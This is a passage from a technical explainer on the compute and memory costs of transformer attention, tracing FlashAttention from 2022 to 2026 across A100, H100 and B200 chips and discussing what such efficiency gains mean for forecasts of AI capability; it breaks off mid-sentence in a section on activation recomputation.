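# Efficiency gains in transformer attention and what they mean for forecasts of AI capability

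## What attention computes and what it costs

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models, process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Attention is the operation that combines information across the text by letting the network's representation of each token draw on the tokens before it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which was built for machine translation. Most translation systems of the time processed a sentence one position after another, which made the work hard to run in parallel. Attention connects all positions in one step, and the paper's larger model trained in 3.5 days on eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation).

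The model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. This hardly mattered for single sentences, but current models accept far longer inputs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a model that takes up to a million tokens. Since 2019, researchers have made attention more efficient by rearranging the computation on the chip, storing fewer intermediate results and skipping some of the comparisons. It is not obvious how much we can infer from these gains about the future of AI, because some of the most widely used methods leave the standard measure of algorithmic progress almost unchanged.

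### Queries, keys and values

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is called the model's width. In each of the transformer's many layers, the attention step multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The terms come from databases, where a lookup matches a query against keys and returns the value stored under the matching key. Attention instead returns an average of all the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query.

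For a single token, the model first takes the dot product of that token's query with each available key: it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, which gives one score per key. It divides every score by √d, where d is the length of the query. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Finally, the model multiplies each value by its weight and adds them up. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation fits on one line:

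Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Dividing by √d keeps training workable. If the components of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so longer vectors give more extreme scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the softmax would then put almost all its weight on one token, making its gradients (the signals training uses to adjust the model) nearly vanish.

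A layer runs this operation several times in parallel, and each run is called a head. Each head has its own learned matrices and works with shorter vectors. The original transformer split a width of 512 into eight heads of 64, which took about as much computation in total as one full-width head. With eight heads, each token can draw on eight different weighted averages of the text instead of one.

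Language models learn by predicting the next token, so they must not use tokens that come later. Causal masking prevents this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives it an attention weight of zero. This excludes about half of the possible token pairs in a text, and a well-written program skips the arithmetic for them. After attention, a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. In a typical design, this network holds about three quarters of a layer's parameters, the learned numbers also called weights.

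### Counting the arithmetic

Attention requires arithmetic, memory traffic (moving numbers between a chip's memory and its processing units) and storage. The unit of arithmetic is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second.

A forward pass, in which the model turns input into predictions, involves two kinds of arithmetic. The first, which makes up most of the computation for short texts, is multiplication by the weights, including the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOPs on every token, regardless of its position. The second is computing the attention scores and blending the values, which involves no parameters and takes more FLOPs when more tokens came before. For every earlier token,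 each layer uses 2 × width FLOPs on the dot products of all its heads together and another 2 × width on adding in the values. Scoring and blending therefore take 4 × layers × width × t FLOPs for a token at position t.

Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass, since each matrix multiplication now needs two more: one to find the gradient for the weights and one to carry the gradient back to earlier layers. The total of 2 + 4 gives the usual estimate of training compute:

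training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By this formula, Reflection's pretraining run for Beam took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, from 23.8 trillion tokens and 23.4 billion active parameters. ("Active" is needed because Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its 501 billion parameters for any one token.)

The formula leaves out the scores and the blending. It goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which gives the forward compute per token as 2N + 2 × layers × context × width. The second term equals the attention count above averaged over a causally masked text, because the average token has half the context behind it. The paper then drops this term. Most of its models processed 1,024 tokens at a time, and at that length the term is about 5% of 2N in a model 1,600 wide.

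The approximation gets worse as contexts get longer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers at Google DeepMind, includes the term that the approximation omits, which is 12 × tokens² × width for each layer and sequence in training. For a typical design, the ratio of attention arithmetic to weight arithmetic is the sequence length divided by eight times the width. In a model about 8,000 wide, the two are equal at around 64,000 tokens, or at twice that length if the program skips the masked half of the attention matrix.

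### An example with 8 billion parameters

In a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, applying the weights takes about 16 billion FLOPs per token. Attention at position t takes 4 × 32 × 4,096 × t FLOPs, or roughly 524,000 for every token already in the text. The two amounts are equal near t = 30,000.

| Position of the token | FLOPs in the weights | FLOPs in attention | Attention relative to weights |
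|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 16 billion | 1.0 billion | 0.07 |
| 30,000 | 16 billion | 15.7 billion | 0.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 16 billion | 524 billion | 33 |

These figures are for one token at a given position. The average over a whole text is half as large, so a prompt has to reach about 61,000 tokens before attention accounts for half of all the arithmetic. *HieraSparse* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in running time, with attention taking 50% of the time needed to process a prompt of 64,000 tokens and 80% at 192,000. In the example model, attention's share of the arithmetic at those lengths is about 51% and 76%. Time and FLOPs are different quantities, so the agreement is only a rough check.

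By the same numbers, the usual formula for training compute misses about 13% of the true total at a sequence length of 8,192 tokens and more than two thirds at 131,072. Developers do most of their pretraining on short sequences, which keeps the error in published compute estimates small. Reflection trained Beam on sequences of 16,384 tokens and estimated that the omitted attention was only about 2% of the total. The share was this low because five out of six layers attend to only the last 512 tokens and a mask stops attention from crossing between documents.

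### Memory traffic and the roofline

FLOP counts predict running time only when arithmetic is the bottleneck, and often the chip is waiting for data instead. A GPU has several levels of memory, and the larger ones are slower. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues) describes these levels on recent NVIDIA chips. The main memory, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sits outside the processor and holds the model's weights. On the chip, a cache serves all of the GPU's processing blocks, and each block also has its own small shared memory and a set of registers, which hold the numbers in immediate use. People often call the fast on-chip memory SRAM, after the type of circuit. An H100, NVIDIA's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 GB of HBM and can read about 3.35 TB from it per second. The shared memories of its successor, the B200, together supply some 35 TB per second, several times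 what that chip's HBM delivers, but they hold only a few hundred kilobytes per block.

Whether a chip waits for data depends on how much work it does with each byte it fetches. Engineers call this ratio arithmetic intensity:

arithmetic intensity = FLOPs performed / bytes moved

The roofline model uses arithmetic intensity to set an upper limit on speed. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives attainable FLOP/s as the smaller of the chip's peak FLOP/s and the product of its memory bandwidth and the operation's arithmetic intensity. Plotted against intensity, this limit rises in a straight line and then goes flat, like a roof. An operation is memory-bound if its intensity is below the corner and compute-bound if it is above. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* puts the corner for an H100 close to 300 FLOPs per byte, based on a peak of about 990 trillion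 16-bit operations per second. An operation that does one FLOP per byte can reach at most about a third of one percent of that peak.

Multiplying by the weights has an arithmetic intensity roughly equal to the number of tokens the chip handles at once, because each weight fetched from HBM can be used for all of them. With a few hundred tokens, the chip's computing speed becomes the limit instead of its memory bandwidth. Attention follows a different pattern, which depends on what the model is doing.

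### Training, prefill and decode

A model answers a user in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, with a full forward pass for each new token. It stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step.

During training and prefill, arithmetic is the main limit on speed because each weight is used for many tokens and each key and value is used for many queries. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* derives an arithmetic intensity for attention of about half the sequence length, which makes attention compute-bound beyond roughly 480 tokens on the chapter's example chip. This assumes that the program keeps the matrix of scores on the chip. A plain implementation writes the matrix to HBM and reads it back, which adds a great deal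 of traffic and takes up memory. For the 8-billion-parameter example, with 32 heads, the scores of one layer fill 4.3 GB for a single sequence of 8,192 tokens.

Activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs, take up most of the storage in training. By the same chapter's estimate, a model with 13 billion parameters might use 40 GB for its parameters, 100 GB for the optimiser's records and around 2.5 TB for activations, even if it saves only one set per layer. A model that only answers questions needs no backward pass, so it can discard activations as it goes, and the KV cache becomes the part of storage that grows.

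In decode, memory traffic becomes the bottleneck. Each new token has only one query per head, but the chip must read every stored key and value to process it, so the intensity of attention falls to about one FLOP per byte. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with the same dimensions as the 8-billion-parameter example, needs a KV cache of 16 GiB at its longest context of 131,072 tokens, according to Wang and Wang, and its weights take up another 16 GB. An H100 needs about 10 milliseconds to read both. The arithmetic for the token, about 85 billion FLOPs, would take less than a tenth of a millisecond at full speed.

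Serving many users at once helps with only part of this. One read of the weights can produce a token for every user in the batch, and with enough users the multiplications by those weights become compute-bound. But each user's text has its own KV cache, and *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains that the attention reads stay memory-bound at any batch size. Memory capacity also limits the batch, since only three 16 GiB caches fit beside the weights on one H100. Wang and Wang found that at long contexts, attention can take more than 60% of the time per output token.

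Large models run on many GPUs, which adds delays that the roofline for a single chip does not cover. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* divides the time of a forward pass into arithmetic, memory reads and writes, data exchange between GPUs, and fixed delays such as the time to start an operation. When developers want very fast output, fixed communication delays can become the main obstacle, and more efficient attention then speeds up the model less.

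### Utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that a program achieves. It applies to a single kernel, a GPU program that runs one operation or several fused ones. Zadouri and colleagues' attention kernel reached 1,613 trillion FLOP/s on a B200 with a peak of 2,250 trillion, a utilisation of 71%. An H100 or B200 rarely exceeds 80–85% of its advertised peak on any workload.

For a whole model, engineers use model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) states it as follows:

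MFU = (tokens per second × FLOPs required per token) / peak FLOP/s

The numerator of MFU counts only required computation. If a program computes a result twice to save memory, the repeated work takes time but is not counted. MFU also differs from the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display, which can stay high while the processing units wait for data.

Comparing MFU between models is risky because developers count the required FLOPs differently. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) follows the convention Google used for PaLM, which includes attention and counts 6N + 12 × layers × width × sequence length FLOPs per token. Reflection counts only 6N. For the 8-billion-parameter example at 131,072 tokens, the attention term is more than four times as large as 6N, so the same run could have an MFU of 38% by Google's convention and 7% by Reflection's.

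This makes the published figures hard to interpret. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an MFU of 43% for Meta's 405-billion-parameter model on 8,192 GPUs, 41% on twice as many, and 38% when sequences grew from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. It cites the PaLM definition. Beam's MFU was 21% in steady pretraining, 13.7% at a context of 32,000 tokens, and 7.7% at 512,000. Some of that decline is probably real inefficiency, but some must come from attention arithmetic that the chips performed but Reflection's formula leaves out.

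Utilisation determines how much time and money a given number of FLOPs takes. Beam's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs would have taken less than three days at the full rated speed of its 6,144 GPUs. The run lasted 21.9 days, including restarts and a short period when Reflection used the cluster for other work.

### Why forecasters track algorithmic efficiency

Forecasts of AI capability often start from training compute, because Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error falls smoothly as compute grows. Compute alone is an incomplete guide, because the amount needed to train a model to a given capability falls over time as developers find better methods and data. This fall is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain from algorithmic progress. If better methods have halved the compute requirement since some base year, a run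 of 10²⁴ FLOPs counts as 2 × 10²⁴. Developers apply the same logic to single changes. For each proposed change, Reflection's team asked how many times as much compute the old recipe would have needed to match the new result, and treated differences of less than 5% as noise. Forecasters call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain. A kernel that performs the same attention arithmetic in half the time can shorten a training run and lower its price without changing the FLOP count or the model's error.

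## Fused attention kernels: FlashAttention from 2022 to 2026

A plain implementation of attention runs as a sequence of separate kernels. The first multiplies the queries by the keys and writes the scores to HBM, the GPU's main memory, as an N × N matrix, where N is the number of tokens. The second reads the scores, applies the softmax and writes the resulting weights to HBM as another N × N matrix. The third reads the weights and multiplies them by the values. Both matrices are only intermediate results, but the GPU writes each one to slow memory and reads it back.

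These round trips limit the speed. With 16-bit numbers, each head moves 8 bytes for every pair of tokens and performs 4d FLOPs on the pair, where d is the length of the head's queries. The arithmetic intensity is therefore about d/2, or 64 FLOPs per byte for a typical d of 128, regardless of the text's length. An H100 becomes compute-bound only near 300 FLOPs per byte. At 64, it can reach at most 214 trillion FLOP/s (TFLOP/s), or 22% of its peak. In the benchmarks in *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024), plain attention with heads of this size reached up to 139 TFLOP/s on an H100 and ran out of memory at 16,384 tokens.

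In the 8-billion-parameter example, writing and reading both matrices for one layer and 8,192 tokens moves about 17 GB of data, which takes an H100 about 5 milliseconds. The arithmetic would take 1.1 milliseconds at full speed. Moving only the queries, keys, values and outputs would take less than 0.1 milliseconds.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a kernel that never writes the attention score matrix or the attention weight matrix to HBM. It splits the queries, keys and values into tiles, which are groups of rows small enough to fit in SRAM, and does all the work on a pair of tiles before fetching more data. Combining several operations in one kernel is called fusion. Many earlier methods had instead approximated attention, using far fewer FLOPs, but many of them were no faster in practice. Dao and colleagues attributed this to memory traffic, which the designers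 of those methods had ignored.

### Softmax one tile at a time

Softmax makes tiling difficult because every weight depends on all the scores in its row. Each weight is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials in the row. These exponentials can easily overflow in the 16-bit format FP16, whose largest number, 65,504, is smaller than e¹². To prevent this, programs subtract the row's largest score from every score before taking exponentials. This doesn't change the weights, because it scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor. But a straightforward program then needs three passes over the row, the first to find the maximum, the second to compute the sum, and the third to produce the weights.

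Milakov and Gimelshein, in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018), found the maximum and the sum in a single pass by correcting the sum whenever a larger score turned up. Markus Rabe and Charles Staats applied the idea to attention in 2021. For each query, the method keeps three running quantities: the largest score so far (m), the sum of exponentials so far (ℓ) and a weighted sum of the values so far (o). They start at minus infinity, zero and zero. When a new tile brings scores sᵢ and values vᵢ, the update is:

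m′ = max(m, largest sᵢ)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) × ℓ + Σ e^(sᵢ − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) × o + Σ e^(sᵢ − m′) × vᵢ

Before the update, ℓ is the sum of e^(s − m) over the scores processed so far. Multiplying it by e^(m − m′) turns every term into e^(s − m′), the value it would have had if the maximum had been m′ from the start. The same multiplication rescales o. After the last tile, o / ℓ is the attention output.

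In a small example, a query has scores of 1, 3, 4 and 2, and the corresponding values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40. The first tile holds the scores 1 and 3, and the second holds 4 and 2.

| Step | m | ℓ | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first tile | 3 | e⁻² + e⁰ = 1.135 | 0.135 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 21.35 |
| Rescaled by e⁻¹ for the new maximum | 4 | 0.418 | 7.86 |
| After the second tile | 4 | 0.418 + e⁰ + e⁻² = 1.553 | 7.86 + 1 × 30 + 0.135 × 40 = 43.27 |

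The output is 43.27 / 1.553 = 27.86. An ordinary softmax over all four scores gives weights of 0.032, 0.237, 0.644 and 0.087, and the weighted average of the values is again 27.86.

### The tiled forward pass

The 2022 kernel applies this update to whole tiles of queries at once. For each head, it works as follows:

1. Divide the keys and values into tiles. The kernel gives about a quarter of the SRAM to each tile, which leaves room for queries and outputs.
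2. Load one tile of keys and the matching tile of values from HBM into SRAM.
3. Load a tile of queries, together with the running maxima, sums and outputs for those queries.
4. Multiply the queries by the keys. The result is a small block of scores, perhaps 128 × 128, which stays on the chip.
5. Find the largest score in each row, take the exponentials, multiply them by the values, and update the three running quantities.
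6. Write the updated quantities to HBM and go on to the next tile of queries.
7. After the last tile of queries, load the next keys and values and repeat.

The kernel discards each block of scores after using it. Besides the inputs and the output, it stores only a maximum and a sum for each query, so its extra memory grows in proportion to N instead of N². In training, the backward pass needs the weights again, so the kernel recomputes them using the stored statistics.

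FlashAttention's output is exact, in that it follows the same formula as plain attention for every pair of tokens, and Dao and colleagues proved that the two agree. On a real chip, the results differ slightly because FlashAttention changes the order of operations, and computers round after each one. In 16-bit arithmetic, the fused kernel is more accurate than plain attention, since it can keep its intermediate results in 32-bit precision on the chip. In a test on random inputs with a few large outliers, Shah and colleagues found that plain attention's typical error was 1.7 times as large as the fused kernel's. A developer can therefore switch to FlashAttention without retraining a model or accepting worse answers.

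### How much traffic tiling saves

Dao and colleagues also worked out how the traffic grows with the length of the text. Let M be the number of values that fit in the on-chip SRAM, and assume that M lies between d and Nd. For one head, the numbers that move to or from HBM are of the order of:

plain attention: Nd + N²

FlashAttention: N²d² / M

The second formula follows from the steps above. A tile of keys takes up a fixed share of M and each of its rows has d numbers, so a tile has on the order of M/d rows and there are about Nd/M tiles. For each tile, the kernel goes through all the queries and outputs, which contain about Nd numbers, so the total is about Nd/M × Nd = N²d²/M.

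For long texts, tiling therefore reduces traffic by a factor of about M/d². With 100 KB of SRAM, M is around 50,000 16-bit numbers, and the factor is about 12 for d = 64 and 3 for d = 128. These figures are only rough because they ignore constant factors. Dao and colleagues measured the saving on an A100, NVIDIA's main AI chip before the H100, using the attention dimensions of the language model GPT-2 medium. For the forward and backward pass together, traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, even though recomputation increased FLOPs by 13%.

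FlashAttention's memory traffic still grows with the square of the text's length, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes. The arithmetic grows at the same rate, so longer texts don't make the kernel memory-bound again. Exact methods also have little room to improve on N²d²/M. Dao and colleagues proved only that no exact algorithm beats it for every M in the range. Saha and Ye (2024), in *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?*, looked at individual values of M and found a better algorithm for chips where M is smaller than d². With d = 128, the SRAM would have to be smaller than about 33 KB, far below what current GPUs have. For larger memories, *On Fine-Grained I/O Complexity of Attention Backward Passes* (2024) confirms that FlashAttention is optimal in both the forward and backward passes. Papp, Sobczyk and Zouzias (2026), in *Approaching I/O-optimality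 for Approximate Attention*, describe approximate algorithms whose traffic grows almost linearly with the text's length.

Once the kernel had cut HBM traffic this far, that traffic was no longer the only bottleneck. In the GPT-2 measurement, traffic fell ninefold but runtime fell less than sixfold. Larger tiles made the forward pass faster up to about 256 rows, after which something other than HBM traffic limited its speed. Later versions of FlashAttention mostly address these other limits, which depend on the chip.

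### FlashAttention-2: dividing the work on an A100

The 2022 kernel reached 25–40% of the A100's peak throughput, while well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80–90%. In *FlashAttention-2*, Dao (2023) traced the gap to the way the kernel divided its work across the chip.

An A100 has 108 processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors. The first version of FlashAttention gave each head of each sequence to one multiprocessor. A large batch of short texts was enough to occupy all of them. But developers who train on long texts usually have to use small batches, and a single sequence with 32 heads would leave 76 of the 108 multiprocessors idle. Dao swapped the two loops, so that the kernel takes one tile of queries and runs through all the keys and values before it moves on. Each tile of queries is then an independent job that any multiprocessor can do, and the running quantities can stay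 on the chip until the tile is finished. Phil Tillet had already done this in his version of the kernel, written in Triton, a programming language for GPUs.

Dao also changed how the threads within a multiprocessor divide the work. GPUs run threads in groups of 32 called warps. In the original FlashAttention, four warps held the same queries and different slices of the keys and values. Each warp produced a partial result for every query, and all four had to write these to shared memory, wait for one another and add them up. In FlashAttention-2, each warp has its own queries and reads all the keys and values, so it can compute its rows of the output without combining results with other warps.

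The remaining change reduced the arithmetic outside the matrix multiplications. GPUs have specialised units for matrix multiplication, called tensor cores, and the A100's perform up to 312 TFLOP/s. Its general-purpose units perform up to 19.5 TFLOP/s. At these rates, a FLOP outside a matrix multiplication takes 16 times as long. The 2022 kernel divided the output by the running sum after every tile. Dao moved this division to the end, so that it happens only once.

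Together, these changes made the kernel about twice as fast without any new mathematics. It reached 230 TFLOP/s on the A100, or 73% of the chip's peak. Stanford CRFM's blog post *FlashAttention-2* (2023) gives the first version's best speed as 124 TFLOP/s.

FlashAttention-2 used the H100 less efficiently than the A100. The H100's peak throughput is more than three times the A100's, but the kernel reached only 335 TFLOP/s on it, about a third of that peak.

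### FlashAttention-3: overlapping work on an H100

FlashAttention-2 performed poorly on the H100, partly because it used instructions designed for the A100. It also ran its steps one after another, even though the H100 can run several at once. A program on the H100 can start a matrix multiplication on the tensor cores and do other work until the result is ready, while a separate unit copies data from HBM to shared memory.

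Overlap matters because the exponentials in the softmax are slow to compute. The H100 can do 989 TFLOP/s of 16-bit matrix multiplication but only 3.9 trillion exponentials per second. With a head dimension of d = 128, attention needs one exponential for every 512 FLOPs of matrix multiplication, so the exponentials take half as long as the multiplications. If the two alternate, the tensor cores are idle for a third of the time.

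Shah and colleagues arranged the kernel so that this waiting time overlaps with useful work. Some warps only load data, while the others only compute, in two groups that take turns. While one group calculates exponentials, the other uses the tensor cores for matrix multiplication. This technique, which they call ping-pong scheduling, raised the speed in one test from 570 to between 620 and 640 TFLOP/s. Within each group, the kernel also starts multiplying the next tile of keys before it has finished the softmax for the current one. This requires extra registers to hold a second block of scores, which leaves fewer for larger tiles.

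The improvement depends on the head dimension, d. The number of exponentials doesn't change with d, but the number of FLOPs in the matrix multiplications is proportional to it. The exponentials take as long as the multiplications for d = 64, but only a quarter as long for d = 256. The measured speeds also rise with d. Without a causal mask and at 16,384 tokens, the kernel ran at 566 TFLOP/s (57% of the chip's peak) for d = 64, 760 (77%) for d = 128 and about 840 (85%) for d = 256. The July 2024 preprint had reported a maximum of 740 TFLOP/s (75%), but Shah and colleagues improved the kernel before the conference version came out.

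FlashAttention-3 also offers a mode that uses 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), which the tensor cores multiply twice as fast. This mode reached 1,300 TFLOP/s. Numbers with so few bits are coarse, and a few very large values in a matrix can make the rounding errors much larger, because the format then has to cover a wide range. The kernel gives each tile its own scale, so an outlier affects only its own tile. It also multiplies the queries and keys by the same random orthogonal matrix, a kind of rotation that spreads large values over many components. The rotation cancels out in the dot products, so the scores would be the same in exact arithmetic.

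On inputs with artificial outliers, the two measures together made the error 2.6 times smaller than in a simple FP8 version. Nearly all of this came from the rotation, because removing it returned the error to the simple version's level, while removing the separate scales made almost no difference. Even with both measures, the error was nearly 50 times that of the 16-bit kernel. FP8 attention therefore trades some accuracy for speed, and Shah and colleagues listed its effect on large training runs as an open question.

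### FlashAttention-4: uneven scaling on a B200

NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation B200 widened the gap in speed between matrix multiplication and everything else. Its tensor cores do twice as much per clock cycle as the H100's, but its exponential units and shared memory bandwidth are unchanged. Chip designers have limited space and power, and they tend to devote them to the operation that matters most. FlashAttention-4, which Zadouri and colleagues published in March 2026, adapts the kernel to this uneven scaling.

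They first counted how many clock cycles each part of a multiprocessor needs for a block of 128 queries and 128 keys with d = 128:

| Resource | H100, per cycle | B200, per cycle | Forward pass on a B200 | Backward pass on a B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores | 4,096 FLOPs | 8,192 FLOPs | 1,024 cycles | 2,560 cycles |
| Exponential units | 16 exponentials | 16 exponentials | 1,024 cycles | 1,024 cycles |
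| Shared memory reads | 128 bytes | 128 bytes | 768 cycles | 3,328 cycles |

At the H100's rate, the matrix multiplications of the forward pass would take 2,048 cycles, which leaves plenty of time to compute the exponentials in parallel. On the B200, the matrix multiplications and the exponentials each take 1,024 cycles, so any delay in the softmax holds up the tensor cores. In the backward pass, shared memory is the bottleneck, so faster tensor cores would not help.

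#### Exponentials in software

Zadouri and colleagues moved some of the exponentials to the general-purpose arithmetic units, which would otherwise have little to do. Since eˣ is a power of two with a rescaled exponent, the kernel only needs to compute 2ˣ. It splits x into a whole number and a fraction between 0 and 1. The power of two for the whole number is almost free, because computers store floating-point numbers with a binary exponent and the kernel can simply add to it. For the fraction f, it uses a polynomial:

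2^f ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

For x = −2.5, the whole part is −3 and the fraction is 0.5. The polynomial gives 1.4141, and dividing by 2³ gives 0.17676. The true value is 0.17678. The polynomial's largest relative error is about 0.009%, roughly 600 times that of the hardware unit. But the kernel then rounds the result to BF16, a 16-bit format in which rounding causes errors of up to 0.4%, so the two methods give nearly indistinguishable results.

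The polynomial needs extra registers, which are scarce, so the kernel uses it for only 10–25% of the exponentials. At 25%, the work left for the exponential units falls from 1,024 to 768 cycles per block.

#### Conditional rescaling

In the online softmax, the kernel multiplies the whole running output by a correction factor whenever it finds a new maximum. Zadouri and colleagues noticed that the kernel can usually skip this step. The maximum only prevents overflow, and any reference value close enough to it works equally well, provided that the sum and the output use the same one. FlashAttention-4 keeps its old reference value until the correction would exceed a factor of 256.

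In the example with four scores, the maximum rose from 3 to 4, a correction by a factor of only 2.7. The new kernel would skip this correction and keep 3 as its reference. The sum would then be 4.221 instead of 1.553 and the output 117.6 instead of 43.27, but their ratio would still be 27.86. When a correction is necessary, a separate group of warps makes it, so the warps computing the softmax don't have to wait.

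#### Two-block matrix operations

For the backward pass, the kernel has to reduce shared-memory traffic. GPU programs divide their threads into thread blocks, each of which runs on one multiprocessor and uses that multiprocessor's shared memory. The B200 lets two thread blocks perform one larger matrix multiplication together. Each block loads only half of one input matrix, instead of the full matrix it would need for a separate multiplication, and the hardware combines the halves.

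The matrix multiplication for the gradient of the queries, one of five in the backward pass, doesn't fit this scheme because it sums contributions from keys split between the two thread blocks. The blocks therefore exchange half of their intermediate results first. Even so, the time for shared memory falls from 3,328 to 2,688 cycles, or from 30% to 5% above the time for the matrix multiplications. The scheme also halves the number of slow additions that thread blocks make to a common total in HBM.

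#### Scheduling and results

A causal mask also makes the work uneven, since later queries attend to more keys and take longer to process. If the kernel starts with the short jobs, a few multiprocessors are still working on long ones after the rest have finished, so FlashAttention-4 starts with the longest. The same change made standard multi-head attention 4–8% faster on an H200, a close relative of the H100.

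FlashAttention-4 was up to 1.3 times as fast in the forward pass as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library. Zadouri and colleagues worked with NVIDIA to add their techniques to cuDNN, and they report that its latest version performs about as well as FlashAttention-4.

Other developers have also worked on these bottlenecks. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) extends conditional rescaling with a kernel that chooses a reference value from the first tile of keys, keeps it for the whole row, and recomputes any tile that fails a numerical check. NVIDIA's B300, a later Blackwell chip, doubles the number of exponential units per multiprocessor, which removes part of the problem that software exponentials were meant to solve.

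### Speed and utilisation across chips

The table shows the best 16-bit speeds the developers reported. Most FlashAttention benchmarks count FLOPs the same way, halving the total for causal attention. Their backward-pass counts include recomputed FLOPs, which MFU excludes, so a kernel's utilisation is not directly comparable with a whole model's MFU.

| Kernel | Chip | Peak of the chip (TFLOP/s) | Best speed (TFLOP/s) | Utilisation |
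|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention, d = 128 | H100 | 989 | 139 | 14% |
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | 312 | 124 | 40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | 312 | 230 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | 989 | 335–364 | 34–37% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024), d = 128 | H100 | 989 | 760 | 77% |
| FlashAttention-3, d = 256 | H100 | 989 | 840 | 85% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | 2,250 | 1,613 | 71% |

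The lower figure for FlashAttention-2 on the H100 comes from Dao and covers the forward and backward passes together. The higher one comes from Shah and colleagues' tests of the forward pass.

The best speed rose by a factor of 7.0 from FlashAttention-2 on the A100 to FlashAttention-4 on the B200, while the peak speed of the chip rose by a factor of 7.2. At its best, each new version reached between 71% and 77% of the peak speed of the chip it was written for. The exception was FlashAttention-3 with a head dimension of 256, which reached 85%, but Zadouri and colleagues did not test FlashAttention-4 at that size. Measured this way, better hardware accounts for the whole increase in speed since 2023.

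The later kernels also contributed to the speedup, because older kernels use a smaller share of each new chip's capacity. FlashAttention-2 reached 73% utilisation on the A100 but only about 35% on the H100. On a B200, NVIDIA measured FlashAttention-4 at 3.6 times the speed of FlashAttention-2 in the forward pass at 32,768 tokens. If FlashAttention-4 was running near its best speed in that test, FlashAttention-2 used only about 20% of the chip's capacity. Without new kernels, attention would have become only about twice as fast between the A100 and the B200, instead of seven times as fast.

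The first two versions of FlashAttention raised utilisation from a low level, which can happen only once. FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 mainly restored utilisation that had dropped with the move to new chips. Given the practical ceiling of 80–85%, even an ideal successor to FlashAttention-4 could be only about 20% faster on the B200 in 16-bit arithmetic. Larger gains on the same chip have to come from using lower-precision arithmetic or doing less arithmetic. *MpFA* (2026), for example, describes a kernel for Blackwell chips that stores queries and keys in 4 bits and values in 8.

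## Recomputing results instead of storing them

FlashAttention's backward pass recomputes the attention weights instead of reading them from memory. Recomputation is older than FlashAttention, and developers use it in many other parts of a model because the activations of a large training run rarely fit in memory.

### Why training stores activations

The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Suppose a single weight w multiplies an input x to give y = wx. If x is 3, a small increase in w raises y by three times as much. The gradient for w is therefore x times the gradient for y, and a program can't calculate it without x. Likewise, the gradient for a whole matrix of weights depends on every number in the layer's input. Since the backward pass starts at the last layer, the activations of the first layer stay in memory the longest.

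Checkpointing reduces this storage by keeping only some of the activations. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, adapted the idea from earlier work on automatic differentiation. They divide a network of n layers into k segments and store only the results at the segment boundaries. When the backward pass reaches a segment, the program runs that segment's forward computation again, uses the results and discards them. At any time, memory holds k boundary results and the activations of one segment, so for layers of equal size it grows in proportion to:

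k + n/k

Splitting a network of n layers into √n segments minimizes the memory needed to store results. A 100-layer network split into 10 segments needs space for about 20 layers' results instead of 100. Chen and colleagues reduced memory from 48 GB to 7 GB in an experiment with a 1,000-layer image-recognition network.

The method requires a second forward pass, which raises a transformer's training compute by a third, from about 6N FLOPs per token to 8N. Applying it recursively within each segment saves even more memory, but the forward computation then grows as n log n.

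### Recomputing only attention

Activations differ greatly in how much memory they take up and how much work it takes to recompute them. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, used this difference to avoid most of the extra forward pass. For one sequence of s tokens, in a model of width h with a attention heads, they estimated the memory for activations as:

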